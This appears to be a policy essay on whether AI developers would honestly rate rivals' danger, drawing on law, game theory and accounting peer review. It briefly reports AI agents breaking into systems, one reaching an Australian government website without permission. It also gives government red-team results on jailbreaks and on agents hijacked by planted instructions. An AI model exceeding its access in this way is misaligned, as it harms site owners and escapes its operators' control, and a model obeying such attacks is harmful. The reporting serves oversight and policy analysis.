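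The criminal law on false statements fits the example better. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a false statement to a federal agency about something that matters to its decision can go to prison for up to five years. The Supreme Court explained in Omnicare, a 2015 case about statements to investors, that a sincere opinion isn't untrue just because it turns out to be wrong, but that a person who states an opinion they don't hold misrepresents their own belief. On that reasoning, a company that believes 1% and reports 3.5% has made a false statement.

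A prosecutor would still have to prove what the company believed. An email reading "we think it's 1%, but put 3.5%" would probably be enough. More often, the company's researchers would disagree with each other, and the company could defend reporting the highest estimate. Companies might also stop writing their estimates down, which would make the survey less accurate and harder to police.

Companies are easier to prosecute for lying about past events than about future risks. In 2020, Indivior Solutions pleaded guilty to a felony after giving Massachusetts's public health insurance programme false data about Suboxone Film, a treatment for opioid addiction. The data suggested children were less likely to take the film by accident than competing products. Investigators could check that claim against records of actual accidents, but no such records exist for a disaster that hasn't happened.

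A rival could also sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, which covers false or misleading statements of fact about a competitor's product in commercial advertising or promotion. A confidential survey answer isn't advertising or promotion. If the company repeated its 3.5% estimate in a sales campaign, it could argue that the number was an opinion. In ONY v. Cornerstone (2013), the maker of a drug for premature babies' lungs sued a competitor over a journal article suggesting that babies treated with that maker's drug died more often. A federal appeals court rejected the suit, holding that conclusions about an unsettled scientific question are closer to opinion than fact when the data behind them haven't been falsified.

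The company would face much more legal risk if it said that its own tests had shown the rival's model helping to design a biological weapon when they hadn't, because that would be a false statement of fact in an advertisement or a report to a federal agency. A developer that wants to exaggerate therefore has a reason to submit a number without an explanation, since supporting facts are easier to disprove than the number.

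## What have AI companies said about each other's danger?

AI developers have said a good deal in public about each other's danger, though no government asks them to rate it. Some have called a particular competitor unsafe. Others have accused the leading companies of exaggerating the danger of AI to hold everyone else back.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Evidence offered | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
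| February 2025 | Head of Anthropic | DeepSeek's model freely gives out bioweapons information | Unpublished company tests | US government tests later found weak safeguards |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | China's government could make DeepSeek's models harmful | Chinese law | Very partial |
| July 2025 | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | xAI released a model without a safety report | The missing report | Anyone could look |
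| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Developers can't recall or fix a model that people have downloaded | How such models work | US government testers agree that users can remove safeguards |
| September 2026 | Head of Mistral | Rivals use the safety debate to cover negligence | Unpredictable AI agents | Supports the negligence, not the motive |
| September 2026 | Head of Domyn | OpenAI and Anthropic are lying about safety | His own experience | Mostly contradicts him |

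None of these speakers put a probability on a disaster, so their statements can't show how much a developer would inflate a rival estimate.

### Anthropic on DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, a cheap and capable model that anyone could download. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed it in a February interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks against giving out this information. He gave no scores and didn't say which version Anthropic had tested.

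Anthropic stood to gain if officials took this seriously. In the same interview, Amodei said Anthropic competed mainly with whoever released strong models, and he argued for tighter limits on selling AI chips to China. But he also said that he didn't think current models were literally dangerous in this way, though they might be later that year or the next. Someone trying to cause as much alarm as possible would have left that out. His argument for the limits was mainly about keeping the United States ahead of China and didn't depend on the bioweapons test.

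Chinese commentators mostly attacked Dario Amodei's motives. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* quotes one who agreed that AI safety mattered but warned against using it as a "shield" for technological hegemony. Another saw a double standard in criticising DeepSeek's safety while inviting its engineers to work in America. None of the quoted comments disputed the test result.

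The best independent check came seven months later from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions, and agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on the American models.

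These results support Amodei's general point that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but they don't confirm that the model had no blocks at all, because CAISI used a jailbreak and tested a later version of R1. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models less capable than the best American ones, which should make them less useful to a terrorist. Estimating DeepSeek's danger means weighing its weaker safeguards against its weaker abilities, and neither Anthropic nor CAISI published such an estimate.

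CAISI wasn't a neutral judge either. The Trump administration's AI plan had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". CAISI's later findings were less one-sided. In 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

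CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to Amodei's original claim because it includes sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models tested but many more than the American ones. CAISI measured how willingly and fully the models answered, but not whether the answers were correct. No publicly known attack hijacked GLM-5.2, although it resisted newly developed attacks less well than the American models did. After this assessment, applying the 2025 hijacking result to Chinese models in general would have overstated the danger.

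CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, while the American models had all the filters their developers include in the public versions. This is a reasonable way to measure what an attacker could do, since an attacker can also download GLM-5.2. But it might make Z.ai look less careful with users of its own service than it is.

### Two more complaints about named rivals

In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for national AI policy, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and warned that the Chinese government could compel the company to manipulate its models to cause harm. DeepSeek was competing directly with ChatGPT, and OpenAI also suspected it of training its models on ChatGPT's answers.

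Testing a model can't show what a government might order its maker to do. CAISI did find that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. That is evidence of political influence on the models' answers, but it doesn't show sabotage.

A complaint about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was much easier to check. In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. Barak said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Marks acknowledged that the other leading companies, including his own, had problems with their releases too. xAI published a report the following month.

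Anyone could see that the report was missing, so it hardly mattered that the critics worked for competitors. But its absence showed only that xAI was less open than its rivals. A regulator would still have had to test Grok 4 to learn how dangerous it was.

These public remarks may also differ from what the companies would write in a confidential survey. Executives know that customers and the rival's lawyers will read what they say, so they might be more careful than they would be in private. But reporters tend to repeat the harshest remarks, and a company that thinks a competitor's safety work is good has little reason to say so publicly.

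### Do the leading companies exaggerate the danger of AI?

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has accused his American competitors of "fear marketing". *Solidifier des monopoles* (franceinfo, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation only to stop others from catching up. In September 2026 he made a different accusation, that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He argued that AI agents with many tools do unexpected things, so companies need systems to contain them.

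Mensch complained in June that his rivals made AI sound too dangerous, and in September that they were careless with it. Both complaints could be true, but the second is valid only if AI agents are at least somewhat dangerous.

There is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic failed to contain their agents, including the break-ins that both disclosed in July 2026. In *A cover for the negligence*, Constantin (2026) adds that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission in September. None of this shows that the companies talk about safety to hide their failures. Much of the evidence comes from their own disclosures, which makes that motive less likely.

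Mistral has an interest in the argument. Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Mistral had just raised €3 billion as it sought to become a European alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral also provides businesses with systems for monitoring agents, the kind of product Mensch said was necessary. The Next Web reports that earlier in the year, after a shutdown at Anthropic, he thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting position.

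Mensch has also played down a rival's model, Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that he told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's own models, or Chinese ones, could find the same flaws. He also said that the French army shouldn't let Mythos scan its code because the army would become dependent on the model. CAISI's results give some reason to doubt that the models are equally good. In a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, an early version of Mythos scored 57% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21%. But finding flaws is a different skill, and CAISI didn't report a score for Mistral.

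Uljan Sharka, the founder of Domyn, went further than Mensch. The European Union has chosen Domyn to build an open-source frontier model, and investors recently valued the company at $2 billion. Sharka told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that AI progress had levelled off and that the companies deliberately trained their models to behave alarmingly. He thought they wanted to prop up their valuations before going public and buy time to build AI that lived up to their claims. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their fears were real and came from private tests and models Sharka had never seen.

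Sharka was wrong about progress. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 46% of CAISI's difficult hacking challenges, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, available by the start of May, solved 71%. METR's inside investigation of the July break-in also makes it hard to believe that the companies were faking their agents' behaviour.

The companies' reply is also hard to check. If the most worrying evidence comes from unreleased models, anyone without the inside access of an independent evaluator has to trust the companies, which would profit from being believed.

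### Who would a slowdown help?

These accusations came during an argument about slowing AI down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that the leading companies must improve their models more slowly. Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would take similar steps. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concludes that the companies really wanted to preserve their market dominance, pointing out that they were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper, so it was not neutral either.

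Some American officials were suspicious too. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told technology companies to stop pretending that their reasons for slowing down were purely altruistic. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering.

However, a voluntary slowdown would be an odd way to protect a lead. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down and Mistral doesn't, Mistral catches up, and Mensch has said Mistral has no plans to slow down. The leaders would gain only if they secretly kept going or if the law made their competitors slow down too. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards. Giving up a release is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though an unreliable model might also have been bad for business.

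Raising alarm can also backfire on a company. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* recounts that Anthropic warned that Mythos was a dangerous cyber-weapon, and that the White House believed the warning and blocked Fable, a supposedly safer version, over Anthropic's protests. The article also argues that Anthropic may be getting the regulatory capture it wants, meaning rules that protect the current leaders from new competitors.

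### Would the rules burden smaller rivals?

A costly rule can still benefit a company if it costs competitors more, so how plausible the accusation is depends partly on which rules the leading companies support.

Some of these rules would mostly burden the leading companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill requiring safety reports from AI developers. In Massachusetts, they backed different versions of a bill. Anthropic's required independent testing every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply, while OpenAI's had neither provision. If the two companies were working together to shut out competitors, they would presumably have backed the same version.

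A draft federal bill's requirements, including safety reports and outside audits, would apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has been doubling every year. If it doubles again in 2026, the company will still be well below the threshold, even though CAISI thinks Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model in the world when it came out.

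The accusation is more convincing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Amodei argues that once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer cut off access, update its safeguards or prevent misuse. This is true, and CAISI also notes that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

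But restrictions on these models would hurt the two companies' cheapest competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they are much cheaper. OpenAI also has an open-weight model and says that Chinese progress is "not an argument against openness". It wants a national framework for such models but hasn't explained how that would work, so it is hard to say who it would hurt.

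The opponents of restrictions have commercial interests too. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Nvidia sells chips to companies that run AI models, so it can sell more if more companies run their own. Microsoft isn't clearly on either side, because two months later it joined OpenAI and Anthropic in raising alarms about AI safety (Revell, 2026, *Top AI companies call for safety measures*).

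In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. The timing is suspicious, but honest warnings would come at much the same time, because a cheap model that catches up with the leaders takes their customers and also puts dangerous abilities in more people's hands. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's best public model had been in February, which gave Anthropic both commercial and safety reasons to worry.

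Amodei also raised concerns well before DeepSeek became a serious competitor, telling the US Senate in 2023 that open-weight models were fine only up to a certain scale. This early warning doesn't rule out exaggeration since then. A regulator can't tell from a company's motive whether its warning is true, so it still has to look at the evidence.

In the 2025 interview, Amodei said that when one company looks much more responsible than the others, regulators have a reason to go after the others. He meant this as a way to get every company to behave better, and it may well work. But a company could also give regulators that reason by making its competitors look worse than they are.

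### Loosening safeguards because of a rival

Some developers' own safety rules also give them a reason to judge a rival harshly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires models that reach its "High" capability level to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

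The framework sets four conditions for adjusting OpenAI's requirements. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. An internal group of safety leaders advises on safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions.

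The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because it would let independent researchers and the rival challenge OpenAI's reasoning. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI can meet it more easily by judging the rival harshly. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's current safeguards would stop all of them. If OpenAI thinks the rival's model would already help 90, it will expect loosening its safeguards to help at most 10 more. If the rival's model would really help only 30, the true number could be as high as 70.

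OpenAI would also have to guess whether the rival's safeguards were comparable overall, since it can't see how the rival monitors suspicious accounts or protects its model from theft.

OpenAI might not need to exaggerate the danger of open-weight models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and found that it answered sensitive biology questions much more readily than American models. OpenAI has treated its own leading models as having High capability in biology since 2025. It could plausibly argue that a rival has already released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although CAISI's overall score doesn't measure how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

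The clause probably still applies. OpenAI later published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and it says there that it will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework. The new document's rules for accepting risk contain no exception for what a rival does. Under these rules, if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't release the model without further safeguards. This may limit how far OpenAI could use the older clause, though it still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

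Other developers have had similar provisions. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 safety framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate it. So judging a rival to be dangerous could have saved Anthropic money and led it to lobby for rules the rival would have to follow.

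OpenAI's condition about staying more protective should prevent two companies from repeatedly using each other as an excuse to loosen safeguards, but only if they judge each other accurately. Suppose two companies' safeguards both score 60 out of 100, and each company may loosen its own as long as it stays above the other. If both scores are visible, neither can loosen. But if each underestimates the other by 20 points, the first will put its rival at 40 and might drop to 50. The second will then put the first at 30 and might drop to 40, and both will still believe they are the safer company.

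## When do competitors go easy on each other?

Two AI companies that rate each other every year can both save money by keeping their estimates of each other's danger low. Under this reciprocal leniency, each company rates the other too favourably because the other does the same. They can start without a secret meeting, because a company that receives a lenient rating one year can give one the next, and stop if its rival stops.

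### When leniency lasts

Suppose each company saves A dollars a year when both rate each other leniently rather than harshly. A company that rates its rival harshly while still receiving a lenient rating gains an extra B dollars that year. The rival then retaliates, and the yearly savings end permanently.

Let d be the weight the company puts on next year's money, so that if d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The future savings are worth dA + d²A + d³A and so on, which adds up to dA/(1 − d). The company stays lenient if this is at least B, or

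d ≥ B / (A + B)

If A is $20 million and B is $10 million, leniency lasts as long as d is at least one third. A company that can borrow at 10% has a d of about 0.91, so it would break the arrangement only if it expected the survey, or its rival, to disappear soon.

Leniency is even easier to sustain in the earlier model of inflation. Suppose two companies each believe the other's risk is 1% but report zero. If one switches to its most profitable answer, 3.5%, it gains about $12 million that year. Once both report 3.5%, each is about $163 million a year worse off than when both reported zero. Leniency then lasts whenever d is above 0.07.

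All this assumes that the rival notices the cheating. If it has only a probability q of noticing each year, the company that broke the arrangement keeps gaining B until its rival finds out, and the condition becomes d ≥ B/(qA + B). With the original $20 million and $10 million, a one-in-ten chance of discovery each year raises the minimum d from 0.33 to 0.83. A one-in-twenty chance raises it to 0.91, and the company that borrows at 10% then does as well by cheating as by keeping to the arrangement.

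When a survey pools many people's answers, a rival is unlikely to notice that one company has stopped being lenient. In a survey of 20 experts, a company that changes its answer from zero to 3.5% raises the average by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the other 19 answers each vary by about two points from year to year, the average will typically move by more than 0.4 points anyway. Even if the rival did notice, it wouldn't know which company to punish, and punishing the wrong one would end an arrangement that was working. Leniency is therefore easiest to maintain between a few companies that deal with each other repeatedly and can see each other's answers.

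Unfortunately, secrecy also shields companies that exaggerate, so publishing each company's ratings would discourage inflation but make leniency easier to enforce.

### How accounting firms reviewed each other

American accounting firms met most of these conditions for 25 years. Public companies must hire an accounting firm to audit, or check, their accounts. After a run of scandals in the 1970s, Congress considered regulating auditors. Their trade body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), offered peer review as an alternative. Every three years, outside accountants interviewed a firm's staff, read the papers from a sample of its audits and published an opinion on its quality controls. The firm usually chose and hired another firm to do this.

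To prevent collusion, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) barred firms from reviewing their own reviewers. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found no breaches of this rule in 1,001 reviews. But a firm could review others only if it had passed its own review, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Every reviewer therefore needed a favourable review from another firm, and a habit of leniency could persist even though no two firms traded favours directly.

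Peer review among audit firms never produced an adverse or qualified report on a major firm, according to PCAOB's *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a 2007 speech by a member of the board that now inspects auditors. The speaker found this unsurprising because reviewers knew they would be reviewed themselves. The speaker also thought reviewers had been too willing to accept a firm's claim that its mistakes were isolated.

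The best-known example is Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Deloitte was reviewing Andersen in November 2001 when Enron announced that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years, and Deloitte then extended its checks. The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review* reports that Deloitte looked at 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. Deloitte's previous review, in 1998, had reported no problems. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) adds that Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's record-keeping and its communication with clients' audit committees, but still passed the firm. Shortly afterwards, Andersen admitted shredding documents about its work for Enron.

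This wasn't necessarily a favour, because reviewers didn't examine audits that were under investigation or in litigation, which probably put the Enron audit off limits. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) describes the extra checks, which covered Andersen's policies, training and guidance on the kinds of transaction that Enron had misreported. The board, which supervised peer review on the public's behalf, also sent its own staff to Andersen's Houston office. A firm can have sensible written policies and still give in to an important client, and a review of its policies wouldn't reveal that.

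The major firms' unbroken record of good opinions is also weaker evidence of leniency than it seems. Hilary and Lennox studied 1,001 reviews, mostly of small firms, and only 41 ended in a bad opinion. The five to eight major firms, each reviewed every three years for 25 years, would have had about 50 reviews in total. If they were no better than the small firms, they should have received about two bad opinions, with a 12% chance of receiving none. Larger firms also tended to get better opinions in Hilary and Lennox's data.

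Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, had more direct evidence of leniency. They examined peer reviews of the five largest firms and found what they considered major mistakes, which the final assessments often ignored. The SEC never finished its report on the reviews. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that it "petered out" after Harvey Pitt, a former lawyer for all five firms, became SEC chairman.

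### What the reviews still revealed

Reviewers were much more willing to mention a weakness than to fail a firm. In Hilary and Lennox's sample, which covers 1997 to 2003 and leaves out Andersen, 96% of firms passed, but more than half of those had at least one significant weakness listed in their published opinion. Each firm could dispute the findings in a letter to the AICPA. The researchers read all the letters and found no disagreements, so the weaknesses were probably real.

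Clients seem to have paid attention. In the following year, the number of public companies a firm audited changed as follows:

| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no weaknesses | 453 | +3.5% |
| Passed, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% |

Opinions had no relationship with how many clients firms gained or lost in the year before they came out, and clients reacted only to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves. This suggests that clients were responding to the opinions rather than leaving bad firms they would have left anyway. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have audited a company that the SEC later disciplined for misleading accounts.

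In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) summarise two other studies with conflicting results. One used an insurer's private records and found that audit firms with bad peer review opinions overworked their staff and took on riskier clients. The other found no significant link between peer reviews and the quality of clients' reported earnings.

Hilary and Lennox's most surprising result is that competitors were the harsher reviewers. A firm was more likely to get a bad opinion from a reviewer within 50 miles than from one farther away, and the effect was about half as strong when the researchers widened the radius to 150 miles. A firm with something to hide would presumably avoid hiring a nearby competitor, which should have made competitors' reviews look kinder. Nobody disputed the findings, so the competitors may have been more honest than other reviewers. Hilary and Lennox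 worry that lenient reviews from non-competitors misled clients.

The researchers also counted the seven national firms as each other's competitors, but there were so few of them that the result mostly describes small local firms. A small firm could choose from many reviewers, and a harsh reviewer might win some of the firm's clients without making an important enemy. The national firms had far fewer reviewers to choose from and expected to deal with each other for decades. The three or four leading AI developers are more like the national firms.

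Reviewers also had a more ordinary reason to be lenient, since a bad opinion could lose them the customer. Lennox and Pittman found that firms were significantly more likely to change reviewers after receiving one. A panel of experts had recommended treating the Public Oversight Board as the reviewer's main client, but the AICPA refused, according to GAO.

### Why public inspectors took over

The accounting firms protected each other most openly when someone tried to investigate all of them. In January 2000, the SEC announced that PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules on auditors' independence from their clients. The SEC had already asked the Public Oversight Board to check whether other firms were breaking the rules. The firms paid for the board through an AICPA body, and that May the body cut off funding for the investigation. The firms then agreed to a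 more limited investigation, but the board couldn't get the documents it needed and never carried it out.

Charles Bowsher, the board's chairman, told the Senate in March 2002 that peer review had brought major improvements in its early years but that people had come to see it as "clubby". The board had already decided to disband. It recommended that inspectors from a new government-backed body review the largest firms. Smaller firms would still review each other, but the new body would choose and pay the reviewers.

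Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) that year. Public companies pay for it, and it employs its own inspectors, whose findings have been much less flattering than those of peer reviews. Lynch reports in *Watchdog faults Ernst & Young on audits* that in 2010 the inspectors found problems in 28 of 76 audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers, 26 of 58 by Deloitte and 12 of 54 by KPMG. These figures aren't directly comparable with peer reviews, which judged a firm's whole system of quality control. The inspectors also mostly choose risky audits (Thomson Reuters, *PwC and Deloitte Get High PCAOB Inspection Marks*), so the failure rate across all of a firm's audits is probably lower.

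Peer review continued for audits of private companies, and it produced the first critical rating of a Big Four accounting firm. Ernst & Young gave Deloitte a "pass with deficiency" for the year to March 2011, according to Going Concern's *Deloitte Achieves Another Unflattering Milestone in Audit Quality*. Public inspectors criticised Deloitte heavily at about the same time. Perhaps reviewers are more candid when an independent inspection would expose a lenient review, though one case can't establish that.

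Public inspection also has gaps. By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year, and it gives no overall rating. Lennox and Pittman found that clients didn't react to its reports, and concluded that less was publicly known about audit quality than before PCAOB inspections began. The board is also politically vulnerable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision to abolish it. The Senate removed the provision, but the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget.

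### Nuclear operators

American nuclear operators have also reviewed each other for decades, and have a better reputation for candour. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspection teams include both permanent staff and experts on loan from other operators. INPO rates each plant confidentially, and the ratings reportedly affect the operators' insurance terms.

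| | Large accounting firms before 2002 | Nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the review | Usually a firm that the reviewed firm has hired | A permanent institute |
| Competition for customers | Strong | Mostly weak |
| Effect of one member's failure on the others | Lost trust, but also new clients | Lost trust and shared costs |
| Routine government inspection | No | Yes |

Most operators were local electricity monopolies when they founded INPO, so they had little to gain from disparaging each other. They could still have been too lenient. Trout attributes their candor to peer pressure, the constant threat of regulation and the fragility of public trust, which an accident at any plant could destroy for all of them. Joseph Rees's 1996 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named for this shared risk.

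Insurance strengthens this shared interest. Many operators insure each other through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO. If a badly run plant gets a good rating and then has an accident, the other members may have to help pay for it.

Accounting firms also faced a threat of regulation, but it seems to have made them more protective of each other. The difference may be that the government already inspected nuclear plants. An operator couldn't keep regulators away by hiding another operator's faults, because government inspectors might find them anyway. Before 2002, an accounting firm that exposed another firm's faults would have supplied evidence for regulation that the whole profession was trying to avoid.

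INPO's effectiveness is harder to judge. Trout reports that commentators have found it very effective. INPO has been willing to hurt a member, and its warnings led to two utility executives losing their jobs, but the operator had ignored its earlier private warnings. The United States hasn't had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, but the government also tightened its own rules after 1979. INPO's confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to test its ratings the way Hilary and Lennox tested the auditors' reviews.

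AI developers compete for customers, as accounting firms do, but a serious accident at one developer could turn the public against all of them, as in nuclear power. A reviewer that the developers funded jointly might share INPO's strengths. However, the accounting firms also funded their overseer jointly, and they used that funding to restrain it.

### Would AI companies be too kind or too harsh?

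A shared threat of regulation can make an AI company understate a rival's danger even if it expects no favour in return. In the inflation model, a company gains $5 million for each percentage point it adds to its estimate of a rival's risk, before any accuracy penalty. Suppose each added point also makes strict industry-wide rules more likely, which costs the company an expected $6 million. The company then does best by understating the rival's risk by half a point, reporting a 1% risk as 0.5%.

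A common foreign competitor also gives American companies a reason to go easy on each other. If OpenAI had to pay a higher fee and lost customers, some of them might choose a cheap Chinese model instead of Claude. If this halved Anthropic's gain, its best exaggeration would fall from 2.5 points to 1.25. Anthropic would then understate the risk if the shared cost were above $2.5 million a point. The American companies would also benefit more from keeping both their fees low, especially if the foreign developer didn't have to pay.

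The same companies could still be harsh about the foreign developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been about DeepSeek. They might also go easy on small start-ups, much as skilled designers on Threadless did with weak contestants.

| More likely to produce leniency | More likely to produce inflation |
|---|---|
| A high rating brings rules for everyone | A high rating hurts only the rated company |
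| A rival's lost customers go to outsiders | A rival's lost customers go to the rater |
| Each company can see the others' ratings | The survey keeps individual answers secret |
| The same few companies take part every year | Companies expect to rate each other only once |
| The rated company chooses its reviewer | An independent body chooses the reviewer |

Both distortions could occur in the same survey. A developer might exaggerate the danger of its closest rival's next model while playing down the risks of a training method they both use, because a high estimate for the method would raise its own costs too.

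Leading AI companies have shown little sign of protecting each other so far. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for not publishing a safety report. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both published faults they found, even though this was the kind of reciprocal review the AICPA had banned for accounting firms. But they had little reason to be lenient, since no fee or licence depended on the results and neither had promised to repeat the exercise.

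### Fines, informers and antitrust law

Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers, and expects the prisoner's dilemma between developers to tempt each of them to break any agreement to collude. This is true if the government holds the survey only once. But Trout wants regular surveys, and would require developers to have taken part in the latest one before a large training run. The government would then survey the same companies repeatedly, which gives them a reason to keep the agreement.

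The proposal's choice of respondents is a better defence against this leniency, because Trout wants the vast majority to be independent experts. Two developers in a survey of 20 could then change each other's fees only slightly, and each would struggle to tell from the average whether the other had failed to return its leniency.

Fines would have to be very large to deter companies from going easy on each other. If leniency saves a company $20 million a year and the government has a 5% chance of discovering it each year, the fine would have to be about $400 million to cancel the saving. Rewards for informers could raise the chance of discovery, since several employees would probably know about an explicit deal. But a modest reward might not be enough for someone who risked being shut out of a small industry.

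Neither remedy works well against leniency that develops without a deal. If two companies merely notice and return each other's lenient ratings, employees have no agreement to report. American antitrust law has the same limitation, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and parallel behaviour doesn't by itself prove an agreement.

An explicit deal would be much riskier for the companies. In FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against dentists who had agreed to withhold patients' X-rays from insurers. Developers who agreed to hide each other's faults from an insurer would be doing something similar. If they agreed to hide those faults from a government survey instead, they might claim the protection that antitrust law gives to companies petitioning the government together. A law creating the survey would therefore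 need to ban collusion explicitly.

Honest companies could also get into legal trouble by comparing their assessments. In the Container Corporation case of 1969, the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers for telling each other their latest prices on request, even though they hadn't agreed on what to charge. In a 1978 case about plasterboard makers, the Court explained that exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, and that the structure of the industry and the kind of information matter. Exchanges are most suspect in an industry with few sellers, and AI has few leading developers.

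Sharing a new jailbreak should carry little antitrust risk, because it helps every company protect its users without revealing anyone's commercial plans. But a full assessment of a rival's next model could reveal the model's abilities, computing budget and likely release date, which competitors could use to time their own launches or set prices. If two developers exchanged their assessments before answering a government survey, they could also agree to soften them, and check afterwards whether the other had done so.

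## Which rules make rivals' ratings more honest?

Fines and antitrust law target deals between companies, but a company can distort its answers on its own. A government could address this by rewarding honest answers more than dishonest ones. Researchers have tested this approach on people who could gain by lying, but those people were tailors, hairdressers and grocers rather than AI companies.

### Paying neighbours to be honest

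In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2022), Hussam, Rigol and Roth recruited 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, a city in western India, and put them in groups of about five close neighbours. The owners ranked everyone in their group, including themselves, on measures such as income, profits and assets. A third of the owners then won $100 grants in a lottery.

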